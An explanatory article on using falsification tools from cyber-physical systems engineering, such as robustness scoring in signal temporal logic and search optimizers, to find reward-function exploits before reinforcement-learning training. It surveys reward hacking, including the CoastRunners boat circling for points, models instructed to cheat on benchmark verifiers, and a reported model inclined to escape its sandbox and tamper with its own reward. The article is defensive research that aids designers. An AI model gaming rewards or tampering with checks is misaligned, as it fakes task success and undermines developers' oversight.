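# Searching for reward exploits before training with falsification methods from cyber-physical systems

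## How reward functions are exploited, and what a falsifier does

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error against a numerical score. People write the code that computes the score, called the reward function, and they often get it slightly wrong, so that some behaviour earns a high score without accomplishing what they intended. Training then tends to strengthen that behaviour. Engineers who test cars, aircraft and pacemakers face a related problem, because a controller may pass every test anyone thought of and still fail in an unusual combination of circumstances. One method they use is falsification, in which an optimizer runs a simulator repeatedly to look for circumstances under which the controller breaks a written requirement. A designer can apply the same method to a reward function before training, to look for behaviour that scores highly without achieving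 the intended goal.

### The reward as a program

In reinforcement learning, the learner, called the agent, acts in an environment, usually a piece of software. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state), chooses an action, and gets back a new state and a number, the reward. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) defines an environment as four objects: the observations an agent can receive, the actions it can take, a transition function that maps the current observation and chosen action to the next observation, and a reward function that maps the same two inputs to a number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. One simulated episode produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions from start to end. The sum of the rewards along it is the return. A training algorithm runs the policy many times and adjusts it so that the actions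 in high-return trajectories become more likely.

The same description applies in principle when the agent is a language model. The state is the text so far, including any tool output, and the actions are the words and commands the model writes. The reward often comes only once, at the end, from a verifier. This is a program that checks the model's output, for example by running unit tests on its code, and converts the result into a number.

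The designer's wishes enter this loop through the reward function, which is ordinary code that reads certain variables and returns a number. Anything it does not read has no effect on the score. The proxy reward is the reward as programmed, which training maximizes. The intended task is what the designer wants done, whether or not anyone has written it down. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives familiar examples of proxies, such as passing unit tests for working code and user ratings for helpful conversation. A reward exploit is behaviour that earns high proxy reward without doing the task as the designer intended. The problem is usually called reward hacking, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as models "converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward".

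OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the standard example, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most players understand the goal as finishing the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect finishing. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

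Nobody had tampered with the game, and its score counter worked as written. The lagoon was there before training began, so a person with a map of the targets and the time each takes to reappear could have worked out that circling scores more points than racing. A program that tried out steering commands and checked the score could presumably have found this too.

### How common exploits are in training

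Developers now train language models on large collections of environments, each with its own reward code, and the counts they published in 2026 suggest that faults are common. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report in *Avalon-M1* that they merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories while training one model across 147 environments. Many of those fixes were for crashes, timeouts and tasks that no one could pass, rather than exploits. But 60 environments returned some form of the reference answer to the model, most often in feedback text or error messages, and 16 gave much of the score for a constant or trivial answer. In one of these 16, the model had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format. A program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.

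Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its production environments for roughly a month from April 2026 and flagged over 10% of the environments during the freeze. That figure combines exploits with broken tasks and misconfiguration, and the company says that its checks miss some flawed environments. Two months before the freeze, it had rolled back three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking.

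Reward exploits can do more harm than wasting a training run. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments it knew were exploitable. In later simulated tests, the model was inclined to break out of its sandbox (the sealed-off computer it worked in) and willing to tamper with its own reward function.

Audits tend to report higher shares when someone deliberately looks for exploits. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers told three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, without showing them the verifier's source code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%), as judged by a language model with human auditing. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they succeeded on 47 of 89 tasks. Another audit, summarized in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026),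 found 323 exploitable tasks among 1,968, about 16%. Benchmarks are mainly used to test finished models, so these shares only hint at how common exploits are in training environments.

None of these numbers measures the rate at which models learn to cheat. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which the model found some exploits by chance, was rewarded for them, and then used them more and more. The chance discovery may take a long time. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports on a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit built in. Qwen models learned to use the exploits only very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for them.

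### What a falsifier does

A cyber-physical system is one in which software and physical parts interact over time, such as a car, a robot or an aircraft. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes falsification in a form that applies to rewards with little change. Falsification needs a simulator, a requirement and an optimizer.

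The simulator is a function *f*. Given a sequence of inputs *x*, it returns a trajectory *f*(*x*). In engineering the inputs are usually disturbances, things the controller does not choose, like gusts of wind or the movements of other traffic. The requirement, ψ, is a statement that each trajectory either satisfies or violates. One of the survey's examples is that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and, at the same moment, less than 100 feet apart vertically. The problem is then to

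find *x* such that *f*(*x*) violates ψ.

A counterexample is a trajectory that violates the requirement and that anyone can replay. A falsifier is a program that searches a simulator for counterexamples.

Random search wastes nearly all its simulations when failures are rare, so falsifiers score every trajectory by how close it came to a violation. For requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for quantities that change over time, the usual score is robustness, the margin by which a trajectory satisfies or violates the requirement. For two aircraft, the obvious score is the distance at their closest approach. If they pass 3,000 feet apart in the first simulation and 1,800 feet apart in a second, where one of them turns slightly earlier, the falsifier might try an even earlier turn next. It continues until it finds a counterexample or uses up its search budget, the number of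 simulated trajectories it may run.

An optimizer of this kind is a black-box optimizer if it uses only the scores of the inputs it has tried, and not the simulator's code. *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) lists simulated annealing and CMA-ES among the candidates. Both are general-purpose methods that, roughly, keep sampling near inputs that have scored well, with some randomness.

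When a designer applies falsification to a reward function, the simulator is the training environment. There is no trained controller to test yet, so the optimizer itself chooses the agent's actions. The requirement is roughly that no trajectory earns high proxy reward while leaving the intended task undone, so the designer must write down at least some check of the intended task. For the boat race, the inputs would be a few minutes of steering commands, and a counterexample would be a recording of the boat circling the lagoon and scoring highly without finishing the race.

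### Why engineers settled for search

Falsifiers look for failures one simulation at a time because no program can check every possible behaviour of every cyber-physical system. The standard mathematical model of these systems is the hybrid system, which combines discrete switching (a thermostat clicks on) with continuous change (the room warms up). Even fairly simple hybrid systems can simulate an arbitrary computer program. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. A procedure that could always tell whether a hybrid system reaches a bad state would also solve that problem, so it cannot exist, and the question is called undecidable. Some restricted classes of hybrid system are decidable, but *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) points out that most systems in industrial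 use are much more complex.

Undecidability means that no single procedure works for every system, but particular systems can still be checked. If an episode has a fixed length, the agent has a finite list of actions and the simulator involves no chance, then running every sequence of actions will show whether any of them exploits the reward function. But four actions over 100 steps make 4¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10⁶⁰, and in practice size is usually the obstacle. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) attributes practitioners' move to lighter, non-exhaustive methods to the size and complexity of industrial systems.

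### What each kind of method can get wrong

Reachability analysis covers all of a system's behaviours without running them one by one, but it is less precise. As *RampoNN* (2025) describes it, the method computes an over-approximation of all the trajectories a system can follow under bounded inputs, which is a set that contains every possible trajectory and usually some impossible ones. If no trajectory in the set breaks the requirement, this proves the system is safe. If one does, the fault may be real, or the trajectory may be one the system cannot follow.

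This is a sound analysis. It never declares a program free of a fault it has, but it may raise false alarms (warnings about behaviour that cannot occur). Falsification has the opposite weakness of being incomplete, meaning it can miss violations.

| | Can it miss a real violation? | Can it raise a false alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| **Falsifier** | Yes. The search budget may run out first. | No. Every counterexample is a trajectory that anyone can replay. |
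| **Sound analysis** | No. It covers every possible trajectory. | Yes. It also covers some impossible ones. |

Both "No" entries hold only for the simulator or model used and for the requirement as written. If the simulator gets the physics wrong, a counterexample may be impossible on the real machine, and a proof may not hold there. This matters less for reward functions than for aircraft, because a policy usually trains in the same simulator that the falsifier searches. The requirement is a bigger weakness. If the designer describes the intended task badly, the falsifier will report good solutions as exploits and miss some real exploits.

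### Before training and after it

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that most known cases of reward hacking were discovered only after they had happened, in frontier systems where controlled study is impractical. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes two ways it looked for such cases in OpenAI's o3 model. It picked out suspiciously high-scoring runs and read them by hand. On a set of tasks where scores could not exceed 1, so that cheating runs did not stand out, it had another model read the outputs and report suspected cheating. Both methods had a very high false-positive rate.

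Others measure a finished model's hack rate, the share of attempts in which it exploits the reward. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures this rate for 20 models on 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports results from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Falsifying a reward differs from measuring a model's hack rate or reading its transcripts, which both examine the behaviour of a trained policy. Before training, only the environment and its reward code are available. A counterexample found at that stage shows that an exploit exists, but not that any model would use it.

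A search that uses little compute before training may not predict what the trained policy will exploit. An optimizer may find exploits too contrived for any learning policy to discover, and it may miss others that a policy reaches after far more trajectories than the search could run. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before launch but still encountered many kinds of exploit for the first time during training runs. They concluded that "the policy is the most thorough auditor". However, they were comparing the policy with code review, so how well an optimizer would have done remains an open question.

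If the falsifier finds no exploit, the designer can't tell whether the reward has none or the search budget was too small. A sound analysis that raised no warnings would rule out exploits, at least those that violate the requirement as written. It is unclear whether such an analysis is feasible for a reward function of realistic size, and how much the designer can conclude from the falsifier's empty result without one.

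## Robustness: scoring how close a trajectory comes to breaking a requirement

A falsifier relies mainly on the robustness of the trajectories it has already tried to guide its search. For requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a few fixed rules define robustness as a single number computed from a formula and a trajectory. The rules are simple enough to apply by hand, and they sometimes explain why a search misses an existing counterexample.

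### The grammar of STL and its scoring rules

The smallest formulas in STL, called atoms, are inequalities about the simulator's outputs at one moment. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, write an atom μ as h(x(t)) ≥ 0, where x(t) holds the outputs at time t and h is a function that returns a number. "The speed is at most 120" becomes 120 − speed(t) ≥ 0. Every other formula combines smaller ones according to this grammar:

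φ ::= true | μ | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The formula φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂, read "φ₁ until φ₂", holds if φ₂ is true at some moment between a and b seconds from now and φ₁ holds up to that moment. In practice engineers mostly write abbreviations. F[a,b] φ ("eventually") is short for true U[a,b] φ, so φ must hold at some moment in the window. G[a,b] φ ("always", or "globally") is short for ¬F[a,b] ¬φ, so φ must never fail in the window. "φ₁ or φ₂" is short for ¬(¬φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂), and "φ₁ implies φ₂" is short for "not φ₁, or φ₂".

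Formulas can nest, which lets an engineer write quite intricate conditions. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give one about temperature: if it rises above 10 degrees and stays there for a minute, it must drop below 10 degrees within two minutes and stay below for 30. (They use metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL with essentially the same scoring rules.)

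Each operator has its own rule for robustness:

| Formula | In words | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| true | Holds whatever happens | +∞ |
| μ | h(x(t)) is at least zero | h(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | φ does not hold | Minus the robustness of φ |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | Both hold | The smaller of the two values |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | At least one holds | The larger of the two values |
| G[a,b] φ | φ holds throughout the window | The lowest value of φ in the window |
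| F[a,b] φ | φ holds at some moment in the window | The highest value of φ in the window |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | φ₁ holds until φ₂ does | For each moment in the window, the smaller of φ₂'s value then and φ₁'s lowest value up to then; the highest of these is the score |

"And" takes the minimum of its parts' margins because it fails as soon as either part fails. "Always" takes the minimum over time for the same reason. A positive result means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative result means that the trajectory violates it. A result of exactly zero could mean either.

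The size of the score is also meaningful, because Abbas and colleagues define an atom's robustness as a distance to the boundary between satisfying and violating it. If a trajectory scores +30, any other trajectory that stays within 30 units of it at every moment also satisfies the formula. They call this region a robustness tube, and it contains no counterexamples.

### A car that must stay at or below 120

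Researchers have been trying out falsifiers on a simulated car with an automatic transmission for well over a decade. In the version that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use, an episode lasts 50 seconds and the car starts at rest. The inputs are the throttle (0 to 100) and the brake (0 to 325), and the outputs are the car's speed, the engine speed and the gear. One of the requirements is that the car's speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds:

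G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120)

The atom's robustness at each moment is 120 − speed(t), and "always" takes the lowest value in the window. The score is therefore 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds, which gives 120 for a car that never moves.

Seven evenly spaced settings determine the throttle over the 50 seconds, and the software fills in the values between them. Suppose the driver never brakes and uses full throttle for the first three settings (at 0, 8.3 and 16.7 seconds) and none after that. The car reaches 119.6 within the 20-second window and passes 120 shortly after it ends, so the robustness is about +0.4. With full throttle at all seven settings, the car reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, so the robustness is about −0.2 and the trajectory is a counterexample.

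A pass-or-fail check would give the parked car and the near miss the same result. Their robustness scores differ by almost 120 points, which can steer an optimizer toward more inputs like the near miss. This guidance matters here because even full throttle exceeds the limit by only 0.2, so very few inputs can break the requirement. Uniform random sampling found no counterexample in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each.

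### The search loop

Two established toolboxes for Matlab, S-TaLiRo and Breach, automate the search. Both work with Simulink, the block-diagram software in which many engineers design controllers, and Verimag, the laboratory that hosts Breach's website, lists models from other simulators as well. Donzé (2020) reports that Breach is in industrial use, particularly in the car industry. The loop, as Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, in *S-TaLiRo*, and Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, describe it for the two tools, goes roughly like this:

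1. The engineer reduces each input signal to a few control points, like the seven throttle settings, and picks a rule for filling in the values between them (constant steps, straight lines or a smooth curve). An input is now a short list of numbers. For the transmission it has ten, seven for the throttle and three for the brake.
2. The optimizer picks a first list, usually at random.
3. The simulator turns the list into signals, runs the model and returns a trajectory.
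4. A monitor computes the robustness of the trajectory.
5. If the robustness is below zero, the search stops and returns the counterexample. If not, the optimizer proposes another list on the basis of the scores so far, and the loop goes back to step 3.

If time runs out, S-TaLiRo returns the least robust trajectory it found. Annapureddy and colleagues suggest that this trajectory can help an engineer understand why a requirement holds, or where to look next. They tested the tool on a model of ten heated rooms, searching over ten starting temperatures and four control points for one input signal. It found a trajectory in which a room became too cold, with a robustness of −0.429.

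Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the toolbox in Python as *PSY-TaLiRo*. The system under test can be any function that takes inputs and returns a trajectory. They connected the toolbox to PX4, a commercial-grade autopilot for small drones. A user can replace the robustness calculation with any other "reward or cost function", and can continue the search after the first violation to look for worse ones. Most reinforcement learning environments are also Python programs, so connecting one would probably take little code.

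Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues point out in *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems* that too many control points make the space of inputs too large to search well, while with too few the tool may be unable to produce the signal that causes the failure. Their tool starts with a coarse grid of times and values and refines it during the search. The number of control points also limits which reward exploits a search can find. A boat already in the lagoon can circle with the rudder in one fixed position, which takes a single control point. An exploit that depends on a long and exact series of actions would need many, so a coarse search could not represent it.

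### How an optimizer chooses the next input

Robustness is hard to minimize because its nested minimums and maximums give it sharp corners and several local minima, and because falsifiers usually can't compute gradients through the simulator. They therefore rely on black-box optimizers.

Simulated annealing makes a random change to the current input x and simulates the result, x′. If the robustness f goes down, the search moves to x′. If it goes up, the search still moves there with probability

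exp(−β(f(x′) − f(x))),

where β is a positive number that usually grows over time. From the near miss at 0.42, a proposal that scores 2.42 has a 14% chance of acceptance when β is 1, but less than a 0.01% chance when β is 5. The occasional move uphill lets the search climb out of a valley that contains no counterexample. Abbas and colleagues use a close variant, which keeps adjusting β so that the search accepts about as many proposals as it rejects. On the transmission model, with a slightly different requirement, one of their searches needed 41 simulations.

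CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of inputs from a normal distribution. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the inputs with the lowest robustness and stretches it in directions that have lowered robustness. If pressing the throttle harder while braking less lowers robustness, the distribution gradually stretches in that combined direction.

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the robustness scores collected so far. For each untried input, the model predicts the robustness and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The method then simulates an input whose predicted robustness is low, or uncertain enough that the true value might be low. Fitting the model also takes computing time, so the method is most useful when each simulation is slow.

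A surrogate model approximates the simulator and takes less computation to run. ARIsTEO fits a surrogate to past simulations, searches it for violations, and refines it as new simulations come in. FReaK fits a linear surrogate, computes the set of states the surrogate can reach, and then solves for the least robust trajectory. It had the best results on most requirements in the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, a competition for falsification tools. A violation found in the surrogate counts only if the real simulator reproduces it.

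These methods can also be layered. *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* puts a tree search on top of hill climbing, so that the falsifier explores different parts of the input space systematically instead of using its whole budget near one local minimum. Other falsifiers use a reinforcement learning agent as the optimizer.

Abbas and colleagues compared their guided search with random sampling, giving each 100 runs of up to 1,000 simulations per requirement. For one requirement on the transmission model, the guided search succeeded in 51 runs and random sampling in none. On two easier requirements, random sampling succeeded in all 100 runs and the guided search in 97 and 96. On two harder ones, neither succeeded. In these results, the score helped only at intermediate difficulty. It is probably worth running random sampling alongside guided search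 on a reward function, since some exploits may be easy enough to find without a score.

### Flat regions

Every optimizer described above needs the robustness to change when the input changes. A gear is a whole number, so a requirement about gears can give thousands of different throttle inputs the same score. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the result as "plateaus" with "narrow valleys". The function is flat almost everywhere, and its low values lie in small regions that nearby scores don't help the optimizer find. Reward functions often have this shape. If a verifier gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a program that is one bug away from passing gets the same 0 as an empty file.

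Akazaki and Hasuo (2015), in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, tested a remedy on the transmission model. They required that the car not shift into fourth gear within the first four seconds. They encoded "in fourth gear" as a variable that is either 1 or −1, so every trajectory that satisfied the requirement got the same score. With these scores, the search found no counterexample in 20 runs.

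They then added an averaged version of "always", which expresses a preference for the car to also stay out of fourth gear from second 4 to second 10. Its score is the fraction of those six seconds that pass before the car first reaches fourth gear. A trajectory that gets there at 9 seconds scores 5/6, and one that gets there at 6 seconds scores 1/3, so the optimizer can now lower the score gradually by finding trajectories that reach fourth gear earlier. The score reaches zero only if the car is in fourth gear by second 4, so the search still looks for violations of the original requirement. With the new formula, 17 of the 20 runs succeeded. When they relaxed the limit to five seconds, both versions usually worked, but the averaged one took a mean of about 108 simulations and the plain one 449.

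Abbas and colleagues handle discrete states with a two-part score. The first part counts how many switches separate the trajectory from a violation, and the second is the ordinary distance, which matters only when the counts are equal. On one transmission requirement, this search succeeded in 94 of 100 runs, against 55 for random sampling, though on another both methods failed in every run. The count requires a map of which states lead to which, so the simulator is no longer a complete black box. Akazaki and Hasuo's approach also required some knowledge of the task, because they had to realise that reaching fourth gear early is a step towards reaching it very early. A designer looking for reward exploits would have to supply a similar idea of partial progress.

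### Quantities that mask one another

A second kind of blindness arises when a formula combines quantities of very different size. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call it the scale problem. Their example is the requirement that whenever the engine turns faster than 4,000 rpm, the car must be going faster than 20:

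G[0,30] (rpm > 4000 implies speed > 20)

"Implies" can be rewritten as an "or", and "or" takes the maximum, so the score at each moment is the larger of 4000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 2,500 rpm and a speed of 50, the two terms are 1,500 and 30, so the score is 1,500. If the car slows to 25, the speed term falls to 5 but the score stays at 1,500. A counterexample needs the car to slow down, but slowing down doesn't change the score until the engine is within a few dozen rpm of the threshold. This masking gets worse if engine speed is measured in revolutions per hour, which turns 4,000 into 240,000, even though the car and the requirement are the same.

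Because "and" takes the smallest margin, a quantity with a small range can hide changes in one with a large range. Suppose a car has four gears, and an engineer adds a redundant check to the speed limit: the gear must be below 5. In fourth gear this check has a margin of 1, so a trajectory that reaches fourth gear scores 1 whether its speed peaks at 60 or 118.

This matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues say that most industrial requirements have the form "if this happens, that must follow", which is logically an "or" (either this doesn't happen, or that follows). A requirement about reward exploits will usually mix quantities as well, since it has to include both a proxy reward, which might run into the thousands, and a measure of the intended task, which might be between 0 and 1.

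ForeSee avoids the comparison by following one branch of the formula numerically and treating the others as true or false. If it follows the speed branch in the gear example, the gear check counts as true and the score is again the distance to the speed limit. The sign of the score still correctly shows whether the trajectory violates the requirement. ForeSee chooses which branch to follow by running a Monte Carlo tree search over the structure of the formula. It tries the branches in turn and gives more of the search budget to those where hill climbing makes progress.

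Zhang and colleagues had a similar idea two years before ForeSee. They treat the two halves of an "and" or an "or" as a pair of slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round an algorithm picks a half to work on, and the payout is how far hill climbing has lowered that half's robustness relative to its past values. Dividing by past values removes the units, so changing rpm to revolutions per hour made almost no difference to their tool. It also beat Breach on benchmarks that are barely affected by the scale problem.

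Eddeland and colleagues tested additive scores, which combine the margins of a requirement's parts by a kind of addition, whereas the standard rule keeps only the smallest margin. Which score worked better depended on both the model and the requirement.

Eddeland and colleagues also note that two logically equivalent formulas can have different robustness. An engineer can write the rule "if A then B, otherwise C" as "(A and B) or (not A and C)", or as "(A implies B) and (not A implies C)". If A has a margin of 1 and B and C have margins of 5, the first version scores 1 and the second scores 5. Both scores are positive, so the trajectory passes either way. But the optimizer has a different landscape to search for each version, and an engineer has no obvious way to know beforehand which is easier.

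### A language model as the optimizer

A numerical optimizer receives ten numbers and a score. These don't show that the first seven numbers set the throttle, or that pressing the throttle makes a car go faster. In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published LLM-Falsifier, which replaces the optimizer with a language model and supplies this information in the prompt.

The loop is otherwise the usual one. A script extracts the names and ranges of the inputs from the Simulink files and puts them in the prompt with the STL formula. The model returns one list of control points, the simulator runs it, and a monitor computes the robustness. If the robustness is positive, the script adds the attempt to the prompt, which keeps the ten most recent attempts. For each attempt, the prompt also includes the outputs at the control points and the critical time, which is the moment that determined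 the score. For the near miss above, the prompt would show that the robustness of 0.419 came from a speed of 119.6 at 20 seconds.

The researchers tested the method on 21 requirements from ARCH-COMP, with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini as the optimizer. They compared it with the best 2025 competition result for each requirement, ranking by the number of successful runs out of ten and then by the average number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 of the 21, including two ties, even though it was limited to 100 simulations per run and the other tools could use up to 1,500. On six requirements, its first input was a counterexample in all ten runs.

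To find out why, they removed the extra information and added it back in stages, using the smaller gpt-5-nano. With unnamed inputs and only scores as feedback, the model needed an average of 25.2 simulations to break the 120 speed limit and failed in one of ten runs. Once the prompt included the names and the formula, it succeeded every time and needed an average of 1.4. The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, an open model they also tried, included the line "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." The names let the model use its existing knowledge of cars to work out the direction of the search, which a numerical method has to run simulations to discover.

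Names do not explain all of these results. For one requirement on a neural network controller, gpt-5-nano found a counterexample with its first input in all ten runs even when the prompt contained no names and no formula, while random sampling never found one. Perhaps the model tends to start with extreme or round values, which happened to work here. The benchmarks are also public, so they may have been in the models' training data. For one requirement about cars chasing one another, the bare numbers led to a counterexample in all ten runs, after 12 simulations on average, while adding the names and the formula reduced this to five runs and raised the average to 59.

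The method also failed where the score is flat. With gpt-5-mini as the optimizer, it never broke two of the four gear requirements, while FReaK broke both in every run, using fewer than ten simulations on average. Each step on the transmission model took gpt-5-mini about 82 seconds, and the whole evaluation cost around $100, so the method is mainly useful when simulations are themselves slow or expensive to run.

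Reward functions usually have named variables too. Given a variable named something like "targets_hit" and a description of the boat race, a language model could presumably predict that circling near the targets might earn more reward than finishing. Names would be less useful for finding an exploit caused by a coding mistake, where a variable does not hold what its name suggests.

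## Stating a reward exploit as something to falsify

An engineer who uses falsification to test whether a car can exceed a speed limit assumes that the limit is correct and treats any violation as a fault in the car. The search varies the controller's surroundings. For example, Gilpin and Fremont look for manoeuvres by one vehicle that make other vehicles crash.

A falsifier for rewards varies the agent's own actions to look for errors in the reward code, which is the closest thing to a requirement that many reinforcement learning projects have. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as only an observation of what the designer wants, made with particular training scenarios in mind. That observation can be wrong, but a search can show this only by comparing the reward with a second statement of the task.

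### The requirement and its robustness

Let R be the return of a trajectory, c a threshold and T a formula for the intended task. The requirement is

R ≥ c implies T.

A counterexample is a trajectory that has a return of at least c and fails T. The return is a sum over the episode, but an atom in signal temporal logic describes only a single moment. The designer therefore adds the running total of the reward to the simulator's outputs and reads it at the last step.

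The requirement amounts to "R < c, or T". The first part has a margin of c − R, and the robustness of the whole is the larger of the two margins:

ρ = max(c − R, ρ_T),

where ρ_T is the robustness of the task formula. The score is negative only if the return is above c and the trajectory fails the task. For a trajectory that earns little, the first term is usually the larger, so the optimizer lowers the score by finding more reward. Once the return passes c, the second term takes over, and the optimizer lowers the score by doing the task less well while keeping the return high. (The two terms need similar scales, or one will mask the other.)

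The natural choice for the threshold c is slightly more than the reward an honest solution earns. If c is much lower, the falsifier will report agents that earned partial credit for getting partway, and if it is much higher, the falsifier will miss exploits that earn moderately high rewards. With a pass/fail verifier, the only useful threshold is a pass. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes reward hacking in coding tasks as a special kind of false positive, in which the output passes the tests but doesn't solve the task.

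### A robot on a line

A robot starts at position 0 on a line. At each of up to 100 steps it moves back by 1, stays put or moves forward by 1. It earns 1 for every forward step and 10 for reaching position 10, which ends the episode. The designer wants it to walk to position 10 and added the reward for forward steps as encouragement.

Walking straight to the goal takes ten steps and earns 10 + 10 = 20. Stepping forward and back for all 100 steps earns 50, because half the steps are forward and the backward ones carry no penalty. Doing this for 90 steps and then walking to the goal earns 45 + 10 + 10 = 65, the highest total possible under this reward.

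Suppose the designer sets c to 20.5 and writes the task as "reaches the goal":

F[0,100] (position ≥ 9.5)

The robustness of this formula is the robot's furthest position minus 9.5. Positions and returns are whole numbers, so thresholds ending in .5 ensure that no score is zero. A stricter version, "reaches the goal within 20 steps", changes the window to [0,20], so its robustness uses the furthest position in the first 20 steps.

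| What the robot does | Return | Score with "reaches the goal" | Score with "within 20 steps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | +20.5 | +20.5 |
| Walks straight to the goal | 20 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Steps forward and back 5 times, then walks to the goal | 25 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Steps forward and back for 100 steps | 50 | −8.5 | −8.5 |
| Steps forward and back for 90 steps, then walks to the goal | 65 | +0.5 | −8.5 |

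For the robot that steps forward and back the whole time, the return term is 20.5 − 50 = −29.5. It never gets past position 1, so the task term is 1 − 9.5 = −8.5. The larger of these is −8.5, so this behavior is a counterexample to both versions of the requirement. The robot with a return of 65 has an even lower return term, −44.5, but it eventually reaches the goal. With the first formula, its task term is +0.5, so the highest-return exploit passes as a good solution. With the deadline, only the first 20 steps count, and the score is −8.5.

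A robot that is merely slow can miss the deadline without violating the requirement. If it stands still for 80 steps and then walks to the goal, it fails the task formula, but its return is only 20, which is too low for the requirement to apply. However, small exploits, such as the five wasted pairs of steps in the table, also satisfy the requirement.

Finding a counterexample here takes almost no search. A robot that picks its moves at random takes about 33 forward steps in 100 and reaches the goal only about one time in five, so most random sequences violate even the first version of the requirement. Writing the right formula is harder. Suppose the designer sees the robot that never arrives and raises the bonus for the goal from 10 to 100. Walking straight to the goal now earns 110, and c rises to 110.5. No robot that misses the goal can earn more than 54, so the first version has no counterexamples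 left. But shuffling for 90 steps before walking to the goal now earns 155, so training would still favour it over walking straight there.

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) includes a similar fault that the researchers planted in a traffic-light controller. Rapidly switching the signals inflates the number of cars counted per second while the queues get longer. A task formula would catch this if it limited the queues, but not if it covered only throughput.

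### Why not train on the task formula?

A designer who can write down the task could presumably use that as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) did so, turning the robustness of a formula into the reward for a robot that places toast. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a guarantee for a reward of this kind. Apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state, the return is a score U, which is at most zero for any trajectory that fails the task. If U* is the highest score any trajectory can get, then

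probability that the policy does the task ≥ (average U) / U*.

If U* is 10 and a policy averages 6, it succeeds in at least 60% of episodes. But the policy with the highest average may not be the most reliable. A policy that scores 10 in 60% of episodes and 0 in the rest averages 6, which is higher than the average of a policy that succeeds every time with a score of 5.

The guarantee covers the task only as the formula describes it, so the robot would still need the deadline. Keeping the reward and the check separate also helps in practice, because a good check can make a poor reward. For example, "the program behaves like the reference solution" is false of nearly everything an untrained model writes, so training on it would hardly get started. Designers add intermediate rewards to help, but *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) warns that agents may "farm" them, as the robot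 does with its forward steps. A check used only in a search before training doesn't have to measure partial progress, and it can be slow or even involve a person.

### Weaker targets

Fully specifying a task can take a lot of work. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) needed a "true objective" for each of 15 environments to compare with the proxy reward. Five experts proposed definitions independently, then went through three rounds of rating to reach agreement. The paper still lists its method's need for well-defined objectives as a limitation. A designer who has no formula for the task can search for something weaker.

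The simplest target is a trajectory that earns more reward than a known good reference solution. The designer doesn't need to write a formula. The straight walk earns 20, so the robots that earn 25, 50 and 65 are all suspect. This works if the reference is about as good as an honest solution can be. Otherwise, genuine improvements will also look like exploits, such as a racing agent finding a quicker line than the demonstration.

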